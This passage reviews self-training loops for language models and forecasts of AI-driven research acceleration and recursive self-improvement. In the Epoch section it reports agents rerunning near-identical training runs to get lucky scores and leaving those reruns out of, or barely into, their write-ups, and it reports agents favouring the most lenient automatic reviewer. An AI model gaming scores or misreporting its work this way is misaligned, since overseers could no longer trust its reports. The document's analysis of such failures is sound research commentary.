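This is a fair objection to many claims that training added an ability, but it also weakens one of Strozzi's own claims. On about 11% of tasks, the starting model found a program that matched the visible examples but never a correct one. Strozzi concludes that no amount of selection or self-training from this model could solve these tasks, but 64 failures aren't enough to show that.

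The experiment, reported in a single-author preprint, used one small model, one artificial language and only two rounds of training. Nothing in the training loop encouraged the model to try unlikely programs, and Strozzi accepts that this could explain why the result differs from ProRL's.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

| | Yue and colleagues, controlled experiment | ProRL | Strozzi |
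|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Straight from pretraining | Already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | Already trained on the text language |
| Length of training | Up to 450 steps | Thousands of steps | Two rounds of fine-tuning |
| Help with exploration | Little | Resets of the reference model, selective sampling | None |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Varied, including many puzzles | One kind of programming task |
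| Largest number of attempts | 256 | 16,384 in the retest | 64 |

Longer training alone is an unlikely explanation. In the controlled experiment by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling as training continued. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series that ProRL started from, and its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% in 300 steps. Version 2 of ProRL, which was trained longer than version 1, gained 12 more problems and lost 12 more.

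Exploration may matter, but nobody has isolated its effect. Yue and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32, which improved pass@k slightly, but the trained model remained behind the starting model at large k. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, without ProRL's resets, lowered pass@128. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same problems with and without each of ProRL's measures.

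According to Wu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues think that training fails to extend a model's reach only in areas such as mathematics, where pretraining has already made the starting model strong. Of the problems that the starting model had failed, version 2 of ProRL solved 9 of 136 in mathematics (6.6%) and 39 of 705 outside it (5.5%). These figures don't show that mathematics is special. However, they exclude the puzzle collection that ProRL trained on, where its lasting gains appeared, so training on the right kind of task could still be important.

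The number of attempts explains much of the disagreement, because the same two models can support either side depending on how many attempts they get. On the dice puzzles, ProRL seems to have gained a new ability when the models are compared at four attempts, but only to have amplified an old one when they are compared at 8,192. Even a very large number of attempts doesn't cover everything a model might write. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues drew each token only from the most likely options, which together held 95% of the probability. A token outside that group can never appear, so training can increase the number of problems a model solves in these tests just by moving a useful token into the group.

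A starting model that finds the right answer to a problem once in 8,192 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't check answers, because they have no way to pick out the right one. For that person, a model that succeeds on the first attempt has a new ability, even if pass@k with a large k counts the problem as solvable by both models.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a replication on Qwen3-14B that cost about three dollars. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The report calls the result decisive, but the drop in pass@64 is equivalent to one problem in thirty.

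*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the findings of Yue and colleagues about standard training but doesn't accept that they set a permanent limit. It argues that training needs some outside structure before rewards can help with problems the model fails on every attempt. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with artificial arithmetic problems support this, since the range of problems the model could solve grew when the training problems lay just beyond what pretraining had covered. But the researchers knew exactly what the model had already learned when they chose those problems.

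## Problems the model sets itself, answered by an outside checker

Once a model has learned what it can from a fixed set of problems, it needs new ones. Some developers let the model write its own, but they then need a source of correct answers. An interpreter can supply the correct output of a program even when the model can't predict it, whereas a vote among the model's own answers becomes less reliable as the problems get harder.

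### Absolute Zero: problems answered by Python

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to write problems about Python programs and to solve them. Each problem starts from a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out the part it can't see. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model may have to predict the output for the input 3 (deduction), find an input that gives 7 (abduction), or write the program from a few input-output pairs and a short description (induction).

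A training step works as follows:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program. The loop discards programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different results on two runs. For the rest, Python's output completes the problem.
3. The model attempts the problem eight times, and its success rate s determines the reward for having written it.
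4. The model also earns a reward for solving problems, with Python checking its answers. Any input that gives the right output counts, and a program must also work on examples that the model hasn't seen.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the same weights for both jobs.

The reward for writing a problem is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of eight attempts at the problem that succeed. If all eight succeed or all fail, the reward is zero, because such problems teach the model little. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve. One success in eight earns 0.875, and four successes earn 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say that the reward is highest for moderate difficulty, which does not match their formula.

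The loop began with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote everything after that. The researchers supplied the interpreter, the three types of problem and the instructions, but no other problems or answers. These are the average scores before and after training:

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
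| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The 7B model's combined score beat the previous best for comparable models, 48.6, set by a model trained on 57,000 curated problems. But that model scored higher on mathematics alone, at 41.6 against 39.1.

The large gains in mathematics are surprising because the loop trained only on code. Some of the gains may come from ability the models already had. The 14B model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B one, which suggests that its starting score understated what it could do. Zhao and colleagues scored only one greedy answer per problem, so the results don't show whether the models can solve problems that were previously out of reach.

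On tests similar to the training problems, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model seemed to have levelled off.

### R-Zero: questions answered by a vote

R-Zero, the loop that Wang and colleagues ran for 15 rounds, does without the interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a model. One copy, the Challenger (Wang and colleagues' "Questioner"), writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. Each round has three stages:

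1. The Challenger trains while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and the share a of answers that match the most common one determines the Challenger's reward.
2. The Challenger, now fixed, writes 8,000 questions. The Solver again answers each ten times. The loop keeps questions on which three to seven answers agree, and uses the most common answer as the label.
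3. Reinforcement learning trains the Solver to give those labels.

The Challenger's reward is

reward = 1 − 2|a − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. It is highest when half the Solver's answers agree. The reason for aiming at the middle is that right-or-wrong rewards vary most when success and failure are equally likely. If the success rate is s, their variance is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Group-relative training learns from those differences.

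These are the average mathematics scores of three Qwen3 models over four rounds:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Each model made all or most of its gain in the first round. The smallest peaked in that round, and the largest kept improving slightly until the third round and then lost 2.6 points. In Wang and colleagues' longer run, the same 4B model peaked one round later.

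### Voted labels and executed code

R-Zero's reward measures whether the Solver's answers agree with each other, not whether they are right. A question with two reasonable interpretations could split the answers evenly and give the Challenger the maximum reward. Even for a clear question, the Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's answers are split, which is also when a vote among them is least reliable. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that the accuracy of the voted labels, measured against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

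In Absolute Zero, the reference answers stay accurate as the problems get harder, because Python returns the right output whether the model solves a problem seven times in eight or once in eight. R-Zero's judge, by contrast, becomes less accurate as the Challenger gets better at writing hard problems.

Better labels did not lead to better mathematics scores, though. When Huang and colleagues compared the two methods, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.4 with Absolute Zero and 49.9 with R-Zero, while Qwen3-8B averaged 52.7 and 53.7. But R-Zero trained on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on programs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject. A fair test would use both judges on the same problems.

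It is also unclear how soon loops without an answer key must stop improving. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own labels and kept reusing earlier ones. Its score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds added little or did harm. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a model for images and text that trained without outside data and was still improving after five rounds. Its average on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in the first three rounds, and average accuracy reached 56.6% after the fifth. Five rounds is too few to rule out a later decline like the one in Wang and colleagues' run.

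### Making each problem slightly harder

A vote can stay reliable if the problems get harder in small steps. A common test is length generalisation, the ability to solve problems longer than those in the training data, such as sums with more digits.

Kellogg's blog post *Recursive Improvement* describes an experiment in which a model learned to multiply longer and longer numbers by training on its own answers. When the researchers kept every answer, accuracy stayed perfect for a couple of rounds but had collapsed on the longer problems by round 10. They call this an error avalanche, because mistakes on one length become training data for the next. To fix this, they filtered out bad answers by majority vote and made new problems only slightly harder than the ones before.

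A small calculation shows why the size of the step matters. Suppose five models vote on each answer and make mistakes independently. If each is right 90% of the time on slightly longer numbers, at least three of the five are right 99% of the time. If the numbers are much longer and each model is right only 40% of the time, at least three are right just 32% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single model. In practice, the models share mistakes, especially when they come from the same starting model, so the steps need to be smaller than this calculation suggests.

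The designers of such a loop supply their own knowledge of what makes a problem harder. They know that an extra digit makes multiplication harder, so they can write a rule that adds one. Kellogg points out that the method needs problems of this kind with clear answers, and mentions mazes as another example but expects the method to fail for creative writing. Few subjects have a measure of difficulty as simple as the number of digits. R-Zero and Absolute Zero avoid the need for such a rule by measuring difficulty on the model itself.

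### Three proposed conditions for continued improvement

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that these loops stall because more data doesn't always give the model more to learn. They say a loop has to produce data with more learnable structure in each round to keep improving. They measure this structure with epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced for observers with limited computing power.

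They propose three conditions:

- Writing and checking problems must be easier than solving them, and the model must get better at writing and checking as it gets better at solving. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes and hard to recover them from the product. If the difference is too large, however, the problems look like noise to the model.
- The model's capacity must grow, either through more parameters or through longer reasoning, so that it can absorb more complex patterns.
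- The loop must look for outside material, such as documents chosen to address the model's current weaknesses, and write new problems about it.

The third condition effectively means that a closed loop will eventually stop improving. The first helps explain why Absolute Zero works, since running a program is usually much easier than finding an input that produces a given output.

The experiments support the explanation of the problem better than the proposed solution. Liu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on problems of the kind used in Absolute Zero and estimated epiplexity by comparing how well a model predicted each token before and after learning the data. Problems that asked for a program contained more learnable structure than those that asked for an input or an output. When the researchers ran the loop for several rounds, the estimate fluctuated instead of rising. They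 also report that the model got worse at solving problems and the problems it wrote became more alike.

They did not build a loop that met all three conditions, so they haven't shown that the conditions are sufficient. They also didn't remove one condition at a time to show that each is necessary. With the same data, the estimate first rose with the size of the learner and then fell, which complicates the case for more capacity. They attribute the fall to larger models memorising the data instead of learning its structure. They caution that structure in the data may not help with the task, and that few researchers have tested epiplexity so far.

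### A growing pool of Lua programs

*The Frontier Must Grow* tests whether a loop with an exact checker keeps improving if each round adds more problems than the last. The model, Qwen3-4B, learns to predict what Lua programs will print. It has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

In each round, the current model reads parts of the Lua manual, writes programs and predicts the output of each one four times. If at least one prediction is wrong, the program joins the pool, with the interpreter's output as its answer. The loop then fine-tunes the original Qwen3-4B on the whole pool. The three rounds add 300, 600 and 1,200 programs, for a total of 2,100.

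Unlike Absolute Zero, this loop trains the model on the correct output, so the model can learn even from a program whose output it never predicts correctly. The filter therefore doesn't need to exclude very hard programs. A program whose output the model predicts correctly half the time has a 94% chance of entering the pool, and one it always gets wrong is certain to enter.

The main test was a new exam with 2,340 programs, written by code after the training had finished. The experiment had four separate runs, and the table gives their average scores. The last column shows a control in which the starting model wrote and selected all the programs and then trained on them once:

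| Programs in the pool | Pool built over several rounds | Pool built by the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | not tested |
| 900 | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 14.6% |

The loop doubled the model's accuracy, but most of the gain came from having more checked programs, whichever version of the model wrote them. With 2,100 programs, the model trained on the pool built over several rounds scored 2.1 points higher than the control (uncertainty range −0.2 to 4.6). The rounds also took 825 training steps in total, compared with 525 for the control. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an improved model writes more useful problems than the original one.

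Returns diminished even with a larger pool. The second round added about 0.8 points per 100 new programs, and the third added about 0.2. Difficult programs also became rarer. The model mispredicted 84 to 93% of its own programs at least once in the first round, but only 47 to 54% in the third.

The result is also little evidence of new abilities. When the original Qwen3-4B could write out its reasoning, it scored at least 47.3% on the same exam. Training taught the model to immediately give some answers that it could probably already work out at length. This is a gain in usable information, but the trained model still scored far below what the original could achieve by writing out its reasoning.

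### An exam made of past failures

The first round looked much better on an older exam of 889 programs, chosen because the starting model had failed them in all four attempts. The starting model got 12 right when retested. The four runs got between 92 and 131 right after one round, and between 192 and 241 after three.

The older exam was made up of the model's own failures, so it could show nearly all the gains from training but almost none of the losses. On the new exam, the model learned 3.8% of the programs it had previously got wrong in the first round of training, but its accuracy on those it had previously got right fell by 37 percentage points. The two changes almost cancelled out because the model had previously got about eleven times as many programs wrong as right.

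The selection of failures may be only part of the explanation. After one round, the models solved about 12% of the programs that the starting model had missed on the older exam and 3.8% of those it had missed on the new one. The older exam used only 25 program templates, compared with 78 for the new one, and it had also guided the method's design.

Arriving at that design took four series of experiments. In the first, gains on the loop's own tests came mostly from the model getting used to the test format. The second used reinforcement learning on the model's own predictions. Its models got only two to four more programs right out of 889 in the first round, and no round produced a reliable gain. The third used the interpreter's answers for training but continued each round from the previous round's weights. Its four runs all improved for two rounds, then one stalled and one got worse.

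The fourth series succeeded on the older exam after three changes at once. It restarted from the original model in every round, used four predictions to select programs, and collected more programs each time. The paper's title credits the growing pool of programs, but no experiment separates the effect of that change from the effects of the other two. On the new exam, the fourth series failed to meet the paper's preset criterion of a gain in every round, because the first round brought none.

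Attempts to improve models on real software projects also showed no clear gain. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's solutions solved 23 of 46 tasks on average, up from 20, but the difference could be due to chance. A 27-billion-parameter model trained for two rounds on its own work did not improve, although it already solved about nine in ten of its test tasks. These experiments differ from the Lua loop in many ways, so they show only that its success doesn't automatically extend to other settings.

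Martin Schröder, the only author, lists a company, Swedish Embedded AB, as his affiliation. The same people ran the training and the exam. He has not released the new exam or the program that generated it, so other researchers can check the older results but can't repeat the most important measurement. The paper is unusually open about its failed tests, which makes its modest positive result easier to believe.

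### When the checker answers a different question

An interpreter always gives the correct result of running a program, but the program may not represent the problem the developer cares about. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), language models write small simulators in which some variables affect others. Changing one variable and running the simulator gives an exact answer to a what-if question, such as how large a tumour would have been if the patient had taken a drug.

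The models build each simulator one variable at a time because they make more mistakes when they write a large one all at once. Astorga and colleagues report that training on gradually larger simulators helps. They also report that a model can improve by training on simulators it wrote itself, though they tested only one round of this.

Most of the training simulators use meaningless variable names, so they contain no medical claims that could be wrong. Turning real knowledge into code is harder. When a 7-billion-parameter model translated a clinical scale for strokes into a simulator, 52 of 100 attempts were correct with the step-by-step method and 20 without it. Python would run many of the faulty simulators without an error and return exact answers based on an incorrect version of the scale.

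*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty in competitive programming. Given one hard target problem, Qwen3-8B writes related practice problems and programs to solve them. Running those programs produces the test answers, so any error in a program carries over to the tests. The model therefore rewrites each problem's description to match what its program does.

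After training on easier practice problems with a correct answer key, the model's average success rate on the target problems rose by 35 percentage points, without any checker for the targets. However, Qwen3-8B had solved every target at least once in 512 attempts, and the method did not help when the starting model almost never found a correct answer. The starting model therefore still limited what the training could achieve.

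### Which limit comes first

When a model labels its own questions by majority vote, the judge is probably the first limit on its improvement. Harder questions give the model more to learn but make the labels less accurate, so ordering the questions carefully by difficulty can only delay the problem. An interpreter removes this conflict. On the new Lua exam, a majority vote among four answers from the starting model was right only 8.1% of the time. Training on such votes would have taught the model mostly wrong answers to programs that the interpreter labels correctly.

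When an interpreter checks the answers, the supply of problems seems to matter more than precise control of their difficulty. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to solve problems, without rewarding it for writing problems of suitable difficulty, and its combined score rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Rewarding it for both raised the score to 46.8, so the difficulty reward accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Variety mattered more than that reward, since the score was only 43.8 when the model no longer saw its earlier problems and so couldn't aim to make new ones different.

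R-Zero gives a similar result for variety but a less consistent one for difficulty. Removing the penalty for repetitive questions lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 3.3 points, and removing the difficulty filter lowered it by 1.7. Training the Challenger, which affects both variety and difficulty, added 4.9 points for the 4B model and 1.6 for the 8B model.

A model's ability to think of varied problems also depends on what it has seen. Yu and colleagues asked models for 1,000 questions at a time and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds without examples and 29 when prompted with an existing collection of questions. So a loop that writes its own problems can keep producing them long after it has run short of new kinds. The simplest remedy is again to bring in outside material.

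## What the training results imply for forecasts of AI progress

A self-training loop changes only a model's weights. AI companies also use their models in a research loop, in which AI systems help write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results that lead to the next model. This loop can get past obstacles that stop self-training. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that couldn't reliably check a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid wouldn't get better at Sudoku if it had to judge its own answers. But a coding agent (a model that can write and run programs) could write an exact Sudoku checker in a few lines and add it to the next round of training.

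Forecasts of very fast progress mostly rest on the research loop, also called recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last generation did. A limit measured on a self-training loop counts against such a forecast only if the research loop has the same limit.

### Which limits carry over

A research loop can change things that most self-training experiments hold fixed, such as the mix of training data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave an agent 11,000 hours of GPU time to find a better data mixture for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The model, the training code and the test stayed the same. The model scored 62.8% with the agent's mixture, up from 58.8% with the best mixture people had found.

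Agents can also improve the way a model learns from a poor judge. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had agents work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with true labels − weak teacher's score)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. If that result holds on other tasks, some of the damage done by weak judges comes from the training method, and better research could remove that part of the damage.

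In both projects, a program could score every attempt, but much research can't be scored that way. If the value of a new method shows only after months of training, or only once people use the model, the loop has to wait for that result however fast the agents write code. A research loop also can't deduce facts that nobody has recorded, such as an unmeasured melting point. It can run an experiment to find out, but experiments outside a computer take time.

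### The case that data and checking will slow progress

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) accepts that models will become central to AI development but predicts roughly linear progress instead of an explosion. Lambert argues that an explosion can happen only if models can keep improving themselves, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

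One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. A model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people, and good researchers have to make many ideas work together without making the model worse at other tasks. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training lies in the final 1 to 3% of performance. Small versions of this problem appeared in the self-training experiments. One model, for example, kept its score on school mathematics while its score on medical questions fell.

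Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the argument that a lack of data could slow AI progress. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, points out that AI research involves many skills that people learn through experience, including running huge computing clusters and producing chips. People have written down little of this knowledge. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough data, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to the timeline.

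Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments (simulated tasks with built-in rewards) for AI developers. He says the supply of experts limits how fast his company can build them. For example, to train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, the company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few of them. McIntyre has an interest in this view because he sells the product he describes as scarce, but he also has direct experience of the shortage.

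### The case that checkable work is enough

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, takes the opposite view in the same Transformer article. He and others who expect fast progress think AI can automate its own research first, because programs are easy to test and AI companies already employ the relevant experts. The automated researchers would then look for a learning algorithm that needs far less data. Davidson argues that such an algorithm must be possible because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, as when a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

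If this algorithm also worked outside programming and mathematics, a small amount of real-world data might be enough to adapt it to each new field. Advocates therefore need to claim only that checkable tasks can teach a model how to learn, not that models already have enough data about law or medicine. Davidson also expects companies to pay for whatever data they lack, and their spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year.

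The comparison with the teenager is weaker than it looks, because a new driver has already spent more than 15 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The main uncertainty is whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and the training experiments give mixed evidence. Absolute Zero's models got better at mathematics by training on programs, but OMEGA's models mostly failed to combine skills they had learned separately. Neither experiment tested whether a model had become better at learning, which Davidson's argument depends on.

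### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The most detailed outside evidence about a working research loop comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

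Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

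METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure METR calls very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

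Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Suppose half the time on a project goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half to waiting for experiments. The whole project then goes only 1.85 times as fast:

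1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

So even a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with METR's estimate.

The acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. METR understood that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon. METR could be overestimating the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

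Anthropic started the project and invited METR to take part. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for such work but receives access and free use of models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

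The benchmark result is therefore fairly well supported, but outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused or whether it is likely to continue. METR seems willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

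### What agents can do without people

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks alone. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the increase may reflect different choices instead of better agents.

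These rates don't show how often an agent could complete a whole project. If a project needs five tasks in a row and the agent succeeds at each 35% of the time, it completes the project only about 0.5% of the time. If it can recognise a failure and try each task up to ten times, the chance rises to 93%. This assumes the attempts are independent, but real agents tend to repeat their mistakes. An automated researcher could therefore benefit more from being able to judge its own work than from a moderate increase in its success rate.

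People also still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher said that his idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

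In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research institute Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with a new training method themselves. The agents had to match the gains from a recent human-written paper that they hadn't seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

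Fable 5 found no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure was 15%.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If a method does nothing and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Both models identified this problem in their reasoning, but Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns and Fable 5's barely did.

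Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training didn't match its results either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

Epoch's agents failed even though they had an automatic score, as Anthropic's did, so such a score doesn't guarantee success. The human comparison was probably much harder to beat in Epoch's test. Anthropic compared its agents with a week of tuning by two people, whereas Epoch used the result of a successful paper. Most ideas that people try in machine learning fail and never become papers, so even good human researchers would often miss Epoch's target. Epoch also tested its agents on only one target.

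In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that a program can't easily grade. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

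The agents had trouble leaving dead ends and made poor use of their resources. According to R&D World, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the automatic reviewers that checked their drafts. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol spent too quickly, using its whole budget in just over two days with about 100 hours left. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges knew the subject from working on their own solutions, which may have made them harder to impress. But the agents' preference for a lenient reviewer resembles what happens when a training loop optimises against a weak judge.

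### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

OpenAI defines recursive self-improvement as AI speeding up the development of future AI. METR's evidence suggests that this has begun. For forecasts of an explosion to be right, each improvement must also speed up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Suppose each step of progress takes twice as much research work as the one before. If each new model also doubles the speed of research, every step takes the same time. If each model makes research only 1.5 times as fast and the first step takes 12 months, the next two take 16 and 21 months. If each makes it three times as fast, the steps take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and the total never exceeds three years, no matter how many steps follow. The most dramatic forecasts are based on this last pattern, though real progress would run into other limits before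 the three years were up.

METR's twofold acceleration doesn't show which of these cases applies, because a company could double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to surpass people in areas where programs can check the work, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, but he doesn't think this leads to a general explosion without a major new idea. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

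Mowshowitz reads the evidence very differently and writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He relies partly on METR, which saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data for the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. Since Anthropic redacted the details, outsiders can't use METR's evidence to choose between these forecasts.

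### Reading rising scores and plateaus

A company's new model may beat its last one because it had more compute, better algorithms, new human data, exact checkers or solutions from a stronger model, so the improvement doesn't show that a closed loop has passed its ceiling. METR (2026) similarly noted in July that anyone who credits AI with a capability gain must also estimate how much human research and training compute contributed.

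A real test would compare the problems a model can solve, given many attempts at each, before and after closed-loop training. Frontier developers don't publish such tests, and most public scores are based only on first attempts.

The plateaus in small models are equally weak evidence of when frontier progress will stop. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, one training method and a fixed set of problems. Larger models are often better judges, and changes to the training method raised some of the plateaus. The purpose of a research loop, whether run by people or agents, is to find such changes.

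The plateaus are evidence against forecasts that a company can keep improving its models just by running the same loop for longer. In the experiments, stalled models improved again when researchers supplied a better judge, new information or a better training method. A forecast of continued progress therefore has to include estimates of how quickly researchers and their agents can find these and check that they work.
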